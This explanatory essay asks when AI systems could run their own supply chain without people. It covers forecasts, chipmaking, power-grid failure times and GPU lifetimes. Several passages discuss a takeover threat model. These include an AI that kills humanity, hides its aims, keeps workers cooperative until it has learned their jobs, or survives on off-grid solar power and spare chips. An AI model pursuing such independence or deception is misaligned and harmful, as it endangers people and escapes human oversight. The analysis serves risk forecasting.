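# When AI Systems Could Sustain Themselves Without People, and Why Estimates Differ

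## The disagreement, and what AI systems depend on today

A self-sufficient AI would be a population of AI systems, together with the machines they run on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if no humans were alive. None exists. Today's AI systems run on chips in data centers, and people mine the materials, make the chips, generate the electricity and fix what breaks. Informed people differ by decades on how soon AI systems and robots could take over all of that work, and some think it might never happen.

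The term comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post of January 5, Cotra (2026) wrote that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thought this was far too soon. That June, the magazine Asterisk published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in which Cotra and Lee set out their forecasts. Cotra repeated her ten-year forecast. Lee said it was hard to put a number on it, but gave a probability of under 10% within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

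Cotra thinks the milestone will probably have arrived by 2036, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance by 2046. Lee has spent years reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, and concludes from them that anything physical takes longer than people expect. Cotra expects gains in general machine intelligence to carry over into physical work, and companies to automate chip production because it would be profitable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, Cotra agreed that much of the wider disagreement about AI stems from different views of how far it would speed up science, infrastructure and manufacturing. The disagreement with Lee is largely of this kind. Both accept that AI today depends on a very large human workforce.

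### From the mine to the chip

The AI production stack is everything that goes into making AI systems and keeping them running. The silicon in chips comes from silica, the main ingredient of common sand, and is melted in pots made from rare, very pure quartz. In Asterisk, Cotra described the start of the stack as mining quartz, turning it into silicon sheets and etching those into chips, which is broadly right but conflates the two materials.

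In comments to the Commerce Department, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US chipmakers' trade body, described how silicon is refined for chips. Furnaces heat silica with carbon to make silicon about 98% pure, which is good enough for steelmakers. Chemical plants turn some of that silicon into a gas, distill it and deposit it as solid polysilicon. Chips need polysilicon that is at least 99.999999999% pure. Five companies make most of the polysilicon this pure, and two of them, Wacker in Germany and Hemlock in the United States, hold about three quarters of the market. If these companies' operators stopped work, wafer makers would run out of polysilicon once they had used up their stocks.

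Chipmaking is also tied to the solar panel industry. Chips account for only 2.4% of the world's polysilicon consumption, and the association reports that makers of the purest grade need high volumes of solar-grade output to keep their plants busy. In a world without people, the finances would stop mattering, but AI systems would inherit plants sized for the solar market and would have to run them at that scale or rebuild them.

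Operators then melt the polysilicon in a quartz crucible, lower a seed crystal into the melt and draw it out slowly to form an ingot. The American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing* describes this as the main industrial method for making chip-grade ingots. One ingot can be seven feet long and weigh 600 pounds, with its atoms perfectly aligned throughout. The crucible's quality matters because it holds the molten silicon. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, lists two companies that produce the quartz around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Their workers dig the rock, crush, wash and sort it, and treat it with chemicals and heat. At least one of the two companies ships its product overseas for more processing. For most uses, the quartz has no economic substitute.

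That work stopped in the autumn of 2024, when Hurricane Helene shut both companies down. Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* reports that Sibelco resumed production and shipments on October 10, roughly two weeks after the storm, while the other company still had no clear restart date. People immediately began to speculate about a wafer shortage. Crews repaired the damage; without them, wafer production would have continued only until the stock of crucibles ran out. The dependence on one district may ease. Goodin reports that in April 2025 China announced reserves of more than 35 million tons of high-purity quartz, although first tests showed a slightly lower purity than Spruce Pine's.

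Wafer makers then grind the ingot round, X-ray it to find the direction of the crystal, slice it with diamond saws and polish the slices, which chip factories need as a surface to print on. *China’s Underestimated Semiconductor Silicon Wafer Industry* (2026), from the policy group Silverado, puts the five leading firms' combined share of the 2024 market at 85%. It also shows Chinese firms going from 3% of world capacity in 2020 to 28% in 2025, so this step has become less concentrated fairly quickly.

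The chip factory, or fab, is the hardest stage. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* describes how machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto it, bake and develop it, etch away the excess, sometimes fire ions into the surface, and strip off the remaining coating. They then repeat the process for the next layer. Finishing a wafer can take six months and hundreds of steps. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only manufacturer of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest layers, and it buys from 5,100 suppliers.

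Lee guesses that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people largely because machines sometimes need fixing, day or night. The *2024 Annual Report* of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, counts 24,404 technicians among 83,825 employees, which is consistent with this guess. ASML also has support engineers in customers' fabs who diagnose faults and carry out preventive maintenance. If these people all stayed home, a fab might run for a while, but it would stop at the first fault that its automatic controls could not correct.

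A fab also depends on the infrastructure around it. TSMC prepares for failures of critical equipment and for interruptions to water, electricity and natural gas. The company uses nearly 10% of Taiwan's electricity, according to Focus Taiwan, so AI production depends on the people who run the island's power stations.

### From the chip to a running AI

Other plants package the chips, test them and mount them with memory on circuit boards, and assemblers build the boards into servers. If this work ended, even good chips would go unused. Technicians then install the servers in data centers, connect them and replace the ones that fail, while electricians and cooling specialists look after the building. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that data centers and power grids need this labor constantly, long after construction ends. Without it, each failed pump or breaker would put some servers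 permanently out of use.

Data centers also depend on the factories that make their equipment. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on data center investment, mentions copper wire, turbines, transformers and switchgear, and notes that companies building data centers already compete with one another for skilled workers. Data centers also need power plants, which require operators and usually fuel, and power lines, which require repair crews after every bad storm. Lee adds the people who climb telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable or crawl under buildings to connect it. These jobs are spread across many places. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, Lee points out, someone has to be at that mine to do the work its machines can't.

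How soon a stoppage would affect AI systems depends on where in the supply chain it happened. If the power failed and nobody restored it, an AI would go down as soon as the backup supply ran out. If the Spruce Pine quarries closed, AI systems already in operation would be unaffected until old chips needed replacing and there were no new ones.

### Why the question is asked

Much of the interest in whether AI could sustain itself comes from an argument about catastrophic risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that losing a conflict with a sufficiently capable AI looks at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". The research group AI Impacts took this image literally, asked what would then happen to the AI, and concluded that it would probably not survive either. The group's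 argument has five premises.

1. AI systems need electricity from an outside grid. People run that grid, and people make and fit the parts that break.
2. Chips wear out as well, after about five to seven years. The supply chain that replaces them has only a few key firms at each step, in different parts of the world, and much of the know-how is in engineers' heads.
3. An AI that lost these people would lose its own means of support, unless it could do their work.
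4. It could not be sure of doing their work without having tried it first, and people would find it easier to notice an AI practicing chip manufacture than to notice one deceiving them about its aims.
5. The AI has long-term goals, and so has a reason to care whether it survives.

In a world like the present one, the future of an AI of this kind would therefore depend on skills it had never used. AI Impacts says that the AI might instead keep the cooperation of the workers it needs until it had learned their jobs, but that these workers would be harder to win over than a small chosen group because they are numerous and live all over the world.

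AI Impacts acknowledges that the premise about goals might be false. An AI without long-term goals might not care whether it eventually stopped running, and then the argument would not apply to it. The group responds that the usual reasons for expecting an AI to want people out of the way also depend on long-term goals, so giving up the premise weakens the original fear as well as the reply to it. That seems right for an AI that plans well, but less so for a case that one reader raised when the post appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is short for transformative AI). The reader described a system capable enough to do great damage but too short-sighted to see that it would later need repairs. Such a system's dependence on people would limit how long it lasted but would not stop it from harming them.

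Another reader objected that the image already assumes an AI that has made itself independent. Yudkowsky's text supports this objection, since he says in the same passage that a powerful enough system would have little trouble reaching capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". AI Impacts starts from "something like our current society", where AI clearly depends on people. Both can be right about the world they describe. They disagree about how quickly an AI could get from that dependence to independence, which is much the same forecasting question on which Cotra and Lee disagree.

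Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a comment under the AI Impacts post. Byrnes agreed that an AI would need people for "more than zero days" and thought it interesting to ask how many more, but objected that the post had not treated the difficulties as problems to solve and so had overlooked "obvious partial mitigations". A separate reply beneath the comment suggested imagining a person with the sort of influence that people may give AI systems in the next decade or two, such as the chief financial officer of a mid-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to help an AI keep running without people. Neither the comment nor the reply named a mitigation. Byrnes presumably had in mind something like a store of spare parts, which would keep an AI running for longer but would not replace a chip factory.

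### Two clocks

Discussions of this subject often confuse two periods. The first is the number of years from now until AI systems could maintain and replace their own infrastructure. The second, called the runway, is how long the existing chips and power sources would keep an AI running before it had to make new ones. The runway starts only if people are gone.

Cotra's "within five years" is easy to confuse with the five to seven years that AI Impacts gives for a chip. Cotra and Lee both forecast when AI systems could sustain themselves without people, whereas AI Impacts estimates how long a chip lasts before it fails.

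The age of a working chipmaking machine doesn't show how long it would keep printing wafers after its last service visit. ASML reports that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, but people maintain those systems. According to the same report, keeping a model from the early 1990s running until at least 2035 requires the company to redesign obsolete electronics, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer old parts, partly because the engineers who knew the machines are retiring.

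The clocks affect each other. Let *R* be the runway, and let *L* be the time that AI systems, working alone with whatever machines were already in place, would need to take over all the missing work. They could sustain themselves only if *L* were shorter than *R*. Spare parts would help by lengthening *R*, and capable robots and practice in using them would help by shortening *L*. One of the LessWrong readers suggested that an AI might inherit enough automated industry to have years to learn how to repair and expand it. A longer runway would therefore make self-sufficiency possible sooner, because the AI would not need every skill on the first day.

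A single *R* is a simplification, because the parts of the stack would fail at different times. The AI would have to master each job before the corresponding part failed, and it would need electricity throughout to learn anything. Chips with years of life left would be useless if the power station tripped and nothing on the site could restart it.

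## What would count as AI sustaining itself

Cotra's definition requires that the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" without people. An AI that learned how to make every repair before it was needed would keep running, but it would not yet meet this definition. In the January post, first published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra counts the "enabling physical infrastructure" as part of the population, meaning the chips, the industries that make and power them, and the robots that build and maintain those industries.

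Cotra wanted a milestone that was less open to dispute than artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy analyst Dean Ball had claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 basically met that standard. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. A world without people is easier to picture than "most economically valuable work", but much about the milestone is still open to dispute.

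### Survival, repair, copying and growth

To survive, the AI systems would have to keep the power on and the chips cool. For a while, they might only need to operate existing plants, but over a longer period they would also have to make repairs. Cotra compares this to the way a living body fights entropy, with robots maintaining and eventually replacing the power equipment and the buildings that house the chips. A data center with solar panels and a large store of spare parts could keep running for years even if the AI systems had no way to make a new electrical transformer.

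Making more copies is harder still, although the first extra copies might be easy. To fit more copies onto the same hardware, the AIs could train smaller models to imitate themselves or make their code more efficient. Cotra expects those gains to run out. After that, every extra copy would need more chips, and therefore more quartz, wafers, buildings and power stations.

To keep growing indefinitely, AIs would have to do things that no industry has yet done. They would have to find substitutes repeatedly as materials and energy sources ran short. They might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own factories and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take new science well beyond what people know, and that the hardware might end up as microscopic machines, something like bacteria, that copy themselves within hours. "Indefinitely"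 means until physical limits stop the expansion. Readers who doubt that space can be colonized may set that limit at the number of AIs the Earth could support.

AIs could make new chips every year and still have a shrinking stock of them. If chips last *T* years on average, and the AIs make *a* new chips per working chip each year, the stock changes at a yearly rate of *a* − 1/*T*. If *T* is six years, the middle of the range that AI Impacts gives, the AIs must replace about a sixth of their chips each year to keep the stock level. If they could make only a tenth as many chips as they have working each year, the stock would halve roughly every ten years. If they could make a quarter as many, it would double about every eight years.

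It's unclear whether an AI population that replaced its losses but didn't grow would count. In the ordinary sense it would sustain itself, perhaps for thousands of years. Cotra's phrase "more copies" suggests it would fall short. But in explaining her forecast, she says that if a plague killed everyone early in 2036, the AIs could probably go on living, growing and evolving "for centuries", which is far short of indefinitely. Someone who required only replacement could reasonably give an earlier date than someone who required expansion up to physical limits.

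The definition is lenient in one respect, because it does not require the AI population to train more capable successors. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population would quickly do so, but intends the definition as a minimum.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A yes-or-no definition doesn't measure partial progress. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) therefore proposed three thresholds for any sector of the economy, based on what would happen to its output if people stopped working in it.

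Cotra uses farming as an example. If nobody could do any farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and the harvest would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000. If farmers kept working but gave up their machines, she guesses that yields would fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

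A sector reaches adequacy when machines could produce some output, however little, without people. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. According to Cotra, chess has already reached supremacy, because a computer wins more games per dollar without a human partner, who can at best agree with its moves.

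In symbols, let *Y*(*P*, *A*) be the output of a sector in which people and AIs both work, and write 0 for whichever is missing. The thresholds are then:

- adequacy: *Y*(0, *A*) > 0
- parity: *Y*(0, *A*) > *Y*(*P*, 0)
- supremacy: *Y*(0, *A*) > *Y*(*P*, *A*)

If farm machines took the place of AIs in these tests, farming would not have reached adequacy, because the machines produce nothing by themselves. It might still look close to parity, since farming would lose all its output without people and more than 90% without the machines. A sector can also reach parity while it still relies heavily on people. If output would fall from 100 to 40 without people and to 30 without AIs, the sector has passed parity, but it would still lose 60% of its output without people.

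When chipmaking reaches parity depends on which machines are taken away along with the AIs. Nobody can make a modern chip by hand, so people without any machines would produce nothing, and parity would arrive at the same time as adequacy. Ryan Greenblatt avoids this in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). He counts a sector as reaching parity when it would be better off firing all its people than going back to the AI of 2020.

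Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research (improving AI systems) and to AI production (the work of the whole stack), which makes six milestones. The table gives her expectations as of April 2026.

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By about 2028 | No later than mid-2032 |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within about a year of research parity | No earlier than mid-2032 |

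The parity dates are Cotra's medians, as Redwood Research reports them. The other two research entries come from her description of the sequence. The remaining production entries are only bounds, because by definition a sector can't reach parity before adequacy, or supremacy before parity.

Cotra expects AI progress in research to lead to progress in production. In the April post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains that AIs that had surpassed human researchers would probably need far less data than today's systems to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make chips. The remaining work would mostly be to install AI in enough places and build enough robots for it to use. By the time of production supremacy, involving people would hinder almost any goal whose achievement an outsider could check, such as generating energy or launching something into space. Cotra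 places that stage well past "barely self-sufficient AI".

Self-sufficiency is close to production adequacy, but the two aren't the same. AIs that replaced a tenth of their chips each year would be adequate at production but would still be dying out. If AI production reaches parity by mid-2032, machines alone must be able to make AI hardware by then, yet in June Cotra and Lee were still discussing what Cotra called "my 10-year 50% forecast" for self-sufficiency. The gap between these dates may partly reflect that making some chips for a time is easier than making enough of them forever. The ten-year figure may also just be a rounder number.

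Greenblatt's median dates are early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a form of production parity that also covers winning wars. He points out that the gap between such medians overstates the typical wait from one milestone to the next. Each step has some chance of taking very long, which pushes the median for both together past the sum of their separate medians. Suppose that one milestone is 2, 4 or 9 years away, with equal probability, and that the next takes a further 1, 2 or 6 years, also with equal probability and independently of the first. The median time to the first milestone is 4 years and to the second is 8, a gap of 4 years, but the median wait between them is only 2.

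The estimated dates for research may already be too late. In November, Cotra (2026) discussed, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR found that the company's AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that automation by AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. A few days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI good enough to replace human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. This milestone is close to research parity, and the forecast date is about three years earlier than Cotra's April median.

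METR's result is mostly about how much slower research would be without AI. It is weaker evidence about what AIs could achieve without people, which is what adequacy depends on. In April, Cotra thought that if AI agents replaced every researcher, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks, but she added that she wouldn't be "totally shocked" to learn that adequacy had already arrived. Probably nobody will know when it arrives, because no company would hand its research over to AIs that could only just manage it.

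### Being able to do the work, and doing it

Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency depends on deployment, meaning how widely people have put AI to work, as well as on capability. An AI might have the skill to run a power plant that people still operate, but that skill alone would not make it self-sufficient. If the operators vanished, the AI would also need robots at the plant, and the grid might fail before it could build them, though Cotra allows that it might find a creative way around the problem.

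Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a similar definition of AGI that leaves out deployment. As ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* reports it, an AI is AGI if, once uploaded into a robot body, it could carry on civilization independently after all humans disappeared. Buterin concedes that this would be very hard to measure. According to Coinlive, he sees the definition as marking the change from a tool that always needs human input to a form of life that can support itself. Buterin's test supplies the robot body, so an AI could pass it in a world with almost no robots, where it would fail Cotra's test. But Buterin's test is stricter in one way, because an AI could keep copying itself without continuing anything that people would recognize as civilization.

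Cotra regards the dependence on deployment as an advantage because she expects deployment to follow quickly. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed. The industry sells little directly to consumers, faces relatively light regulation and likes new technology. AI companies are already automating their own research as fast as they can, and chip designers probably are too. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could enter its business. Cotra thinks earlier AI systems would already be doing much of the work by then, so a better model could fit into existing arrangements. She calls the length of the lag an open research problem.

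There is a good case for a longer timeline. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra discuss how developers of something like a self-driving car have to test it in real conditions and wait for failures they can learn from, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Managers of a chip fab have obvious reasons to be just as cautious, since they may wait months to see the result of a change. Denain and Rivière (2026) point to a simpler obstacle in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*. Even if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, factories would still have to build them, whereas software can be copied. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype of a humanlike robot to the hundred million or more cheap, repairable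 ones that would be needed.

Cotra's reasons are most convincing for AI companies and chip designers, where much of the work is done on computers. They are less convincing for electricity grids, which governments regulate closely, and for mines, which an AI company would have to buy or whose owners it would have to persuade. Some of the apparent disagreement arises because Cotra and Lee measure from different starting points. Cotra counts from when AI can handle every part of its own production, and she expects much automation to be in place by then. Lee counts from the first good robot, so a decade of building robots could come after Lee's starting point but before Cotra's.

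Greenblatt's forecast takes a middle position. It allows a brief period after people are gone in which AIs may adapt existing robots and factories to new uses, but without further progress in AI. The length of this period matters a great deal, because a few months would help an AI that already had suitable robots in the wrong places, while several years might let it build the robots from scratch.

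### Hard cases

An AI that copies itself onto rented servers could multiply very quickly, but people would still own, power and repair every machine it used. If those people disappeared and the grid failed, all the copies would stop, however many there were. An AI's success at copying itself is therefore little evidence of how close it is to self-sufficiency.

A harder case is an AI that runs the whole production stack by telling people what to do. Cotra and Lee discussed a version in which workers without special skills wear cameras on their heads and earpieces, and the AI supplies all the expertise. It fails Cotra's definition, since the work would stop if the workers died. Still, it would have solved a large part of the problem, because it would no longer depend on what chip engineers know. Lee thinks that this arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything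 people do at a reasonable cost, although he hopes that people wouldn't put up with it. (Directing labor in this way could also raise output, which is a separate matter from independence.)

One milestone short of full self-sufficiency is an AI that needs only 1,000 people. Cotra imagines them working alongside millions of robots and doing the remaining tasks, as in a nearly automated factory where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee believes the AI would need far more people. He also argues that an AI that needed only 1,000 humanlike bodies could manage with robots that broke down every week, because it could keep replacing them. The 1,000-person milestone would then be very close to full self-sufficiency. This argument assumes that even a poor robot could do the people's jobs for a few days at a time, so it fails if the people are needed for jobs that no robot can do.

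What the 1,000 people know also matters. An AI could train replacements for porters, but if it relied on 1,000 fab specialists for knowledge it lacked, losing a few dozen might stop it. In either case the people would need food, medical care and eventually successors, so the AI would have to maintain a small human society as well as its own machines. Still, needing 1,000 cooperative people is very different from needing a large part of the world's workforce. Cotra suspects that weaker milestones like this will prove more useful for policy than complete self-sufficiency, which she expects to come fairly late.

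An AI that lasts thirty years and then stops also fails Cotra's definition, but this could happen in at least two ways. One AI might rely on a huge store of spare chips and never make any. Another might mine, manufacture and expand for thirty years, then run out of a material it couldn't replace. The first has only enough spares to last a long time, whereas the second has done nearly everything in the definition except keep going. A forecaster who cared about whether AI could outlast people for a generation would count both.

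Real systems may be harder to classify than any of these. Cotra expects a period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are common, and people still do a few scattered tasks in the stack. Nobody would then be sure whether the system still needed those people, and the only conclusive test would be to remove them and see whether it kept running.

### How the definition moves the date

Two people could agree on when each of these developments will happen and still give very different dates for when AI will be able to sustain itself. Suppose both expect an AI capable of directing every job in the stack by 2035, a good general-purpose robot by 2040, a stack that needs only 1,000 people by 2055 and one that needs nobody by 2065. One of them might answer 2035, thinking of the AI's knowledge, while the other answers 2065, thinking of when the stack will need nobody.

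In their conversation, Cotra recalls Lee writing that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years. Lee puts self-sufficiency itself decades later, largely because AI would also need physical bodies.

Cotra writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". By her own dates, counting from April 2026, research adequacy was at most about two years away, research parity a little under four and production parity a little over six.

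Some changes of definition matter much less than that. Redwood Research reports that Greenblatt puts the probability of research parity by the end of 2028 at 30%, and at perhaps 26% for a much stricter standard, under which firing everyone would slow research by only about 5%. Greenblatt evidently expects human researchers to become almost unnecessary soon after AIs overtake them as a group. Changing the standard from doing research to running mines and power plants moves the date far more, because that work requires machines that someone has to build.

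However, differing definitions can't explain all of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee. They gave their forecasts in June just after hearing the same definition, in which every human is dead and the AIs are still expanding, but their medians were about forty years apart.

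## How long existing chips and power would last without people

Estimates of how long existing chips and power would last without people differ almost as widely as forecasts of when AI systems could sustain themselves. In a 2025 exchange in the comments under one of Steven Byrnes's essays, a reader expected an AI's machines to fail within weeks or months if people were gone, while Byrnes expected them to last for decades.

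### An AI with a solar panel and two robots

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses an old scenario in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computing hardware. A reader objected that robots and solar cells depend on modern industry and would soon stop working without it. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone dies at once, leaving an AI about as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. Each time the robots find another chip and another panel, the AI can start another copy of itself. Byrnes asked what would break within weeks or months.

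Byrnes wrote that solar cells work for 30 years and that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems, reportedly last for decades. Byrnes expected the AI to keep its GPUs free of dust and much cooler than their specifications require, because it couldn't replace them. It could find decent GPUs in the houses on any street and, Byrnes thought, hundreds of millions more in big data centers. Byrnes accepted that the AI would need a long time to set up a chip supply chain, even using simpler machines than people do, but thought it would have enough time.

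The reader answered that power stations would break down, the grid would collapse within days and the AI would lose electricity within two weeks. Byrnes replied that the story included a solar panel for this reason. Connecting a chip to it would take some work, since home solar systems where Byrnes lives shut down when the grid does, but Byrnes thought a resourceful electrical engineer could do it with car batteries, wire and the electronics already attached to the panel. The reader said they hadn't realized the AI was off the grid, and agreed that an AI in that position could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

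For much of the exchange, Byrnes and the reader were describing different machines. They still disagreed about how much computing hardware the first AI systems able to transform the world would need, with the reader expecting more than Byrnes did. An AI that fits on one chip can run on rooftop solar panels, whereas one that needs a whole data center needs something like a power station.

### How soon the grid would fail

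Nobody has left a national grid unattended to see what happens, so the evidence is mostly engineers' judgment. SDStaff Una, an engineer who answered readers' questions for The Straight Dope, gave detailed estimates for the United States and Canada some time after the blackout of August 2003. (The question was about a zombie film.)

Coal plants would probably fail first. Bulldozers push the coal onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers inside the plant. Full bunkers hold roughly 8 to 24 hours' worth, but output could start to fall two to four hours after the bulldozers stop. Someone also has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Gas turbines need less attention, and at one plant they ran almost unattended for three days at a time. But the pipelines that supply them would probably lose pressure within one to three days. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants would last longer.

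Una also considered a case in which operators have some warning and stay at their posts, but fuel deliveries eventually stop.

| Type of plant | Nobody at the controls | Operators stay, deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours for many plants | 45 to 60 days, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Gas | About one to three days | Little or no fuel on site |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more |
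| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |

A plant that could run unattended for a week might still shut down on the first day, because failures can spread between plants on the same grid. In the 2003 blackout, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours, although operators were trying to stop it. Una guessed that an unstaffed grid would have scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours, and that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours, apart from a few areas near hydroelectric dams. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also predicted that fossil-fuel plants would shut down within a day and set off cascading failures. Coal supplied about half of US electricity when Una wrote and supplies far less now, but much of the replacement is gas, which would add a day or two at best.

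The reader's estimate for the grid was therefore reasonable and perhaps even generous. An AI that could operate the controls itself might do much better. The right-hand column of the table, which covers plants with competent operators and no new fuel, gives a rough idea of how much better. Hydroelectric power looks best because rain refills the reservoir.

Restarting a grid is harder than keeping one running. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *About 25% of U.S. power plants can start up within an hour* notes that some plants, especially coal and nuclear ones, need more than half a day to reach full output from cold. During the 2003 blackout, operators kept nearly 6,000 megawatts of power running in an area of western New York and used it to restart the grid days later. Una thought this area would have lost power too if people hadn't isolated it from the failing lines.

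Backup generators would not help for long. National Geographic reported that the diesel generators at places such as hospitals and military bases are usually designed to run for 24 hours or less, and that most would stop within a day or two if nobody refilled the tanks and checked the oil. Large data centers may store more fuel, but it would still run out. If no copy of the AI was running somewhere else by then, nothing would be left to restart it.

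### Panels, batteries and inverters

An AI with its own solar panels avoids most of these problems. Byrnes's estimate that a panel lasts 30 years is reasonable if it means the panel still produces useful power, not that it performs like new. *Pushing the Frontiers for Floating Solar Photovoltaics* (2026) models a 398-megawatt plant on a reservoir. Its yearly output falls from about 822 gigawatt-hours to between 630 and 640 by year 25, a loss of nearly a quarter. The decline comes from an assumed aging rate, which works out to about 1.1% a year. Measured losses can be much smaller. *Production of Upgraded Metallurgical Grade (UMG) silicon* (2026) describes a test site at Ávila, Spain, where ordinary silicon panels lost about 0.2% a year, though over only two years.

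*How do sub-bandgap reflectors affect the performance of photovoltaic modules?* (2026) gives a simple way to turn such rates into lifetimes. If a panel loses power at a yearly rate *k*, its output after *t* years is e^(−*kt*) times its original output, and it falls to 80% after −ln(0.8)/*k* years. At 1.1% a year that takes about 20 years, and at 0.2% about 112. The second number is unreliable because the formula assumes that the panel keeps aging in the same way for a century.

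Other parts of a panel may fail before the silicon does. *Statistical and Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Degradation of Polymeric Materials* (Hong and Gu, 2026) identifies ultraviolet light as the main cause of failure in the plastics that panels contain. Once the plastic layers that protect the cells crack or peel, water can reach the metal contacts. Dirt also builds up on uncleaned panels, although robots that can collect panels could presumably clean them too.

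Batteries and inverters wear out sooner. An inverter, which turns a panel's direct current into alternating current, commonly lasts 10 to 15 years, and a lithium-ion battery in daily use lasts about as long. An ordinary car battery would probably fail within a year if the AI drained it every night, because it is designed to start engines. But the AI could manage without either an inverter or a battery. Chips run on direct current, so a simple voltage converter could replace the inverter. Without a battery, the AI could save its work at dusk and restart in the morning, but it would lose more than half of its running time and depend on the system starting by itself each day.

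According to National Geographic, a local network with solar or wind power, batteries and automatic controls could run unattended for days, weeks or possibly years. That is far longer than the grid would last, but the estimate doesn't extend to thirty years. For the network to last that long, something would have to replace its batteries, converters and cables several times.

### What counts as a failed chip

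Published lifetimes for GPUs range from under three years to decades, partly because people count different things. The lowest number is the worst supported. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the common claim that GPUs last "three years at the most" to a post by an anonymous investor quoting an anonymous Google architect, apparently from a paid interview. As counterevidence, Goedecke cites Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilization. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020.

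Other estimates are of when a chip stops being worth its electricity. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, puts the useful life of the company's chips, servers and networking equipment at five to six years. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes an estimate that AI chips may last five to ten years physically but only three to five economically. AI Impacts' estimate of five to seven years is close to both ranges. If people were gone, no competitor would have newer chips, and the AI would have no financial reason to discard a working one. If it had only a few solar panels, it might still prefer its most efficient chips.

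The same article quotes David Bader, a professor of data science, as saying that about 9% of GPUs fail each year. This figure probably comes from Meta's records of training Llama 3, a large language model. Data Center Dynamics reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. Those 220 faults amount to 1.3% of the GPUs in 54 days, or 9% over a year. But Meta was counting interruptions to training, and a GPU can interrupt training and then work normally for years.

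Some of these GPUs may have needed only a restart. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, separates failures that a restart fixes from those that require a person or machine to reset, repair or replace the hardware. In 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, a restart on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. In another study, with 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could have fixed 73%. Applied to Meta's 9%, these shares would leave between 2.4% and 7% of GPUs a year needing more than a restart. The estimate is inexact because the shares cover software failures as well as hardware ones.

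Even that may overstate the losses, because many of the remaining faults need only a reset. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs over 55 days in late 2025. Of 17 failures, 10 produced an error code from the GPU's driver, and the recommended remedy for all 10 was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. Three of the 63 servers also accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, so a count of failures overstates how many different machines are failing.

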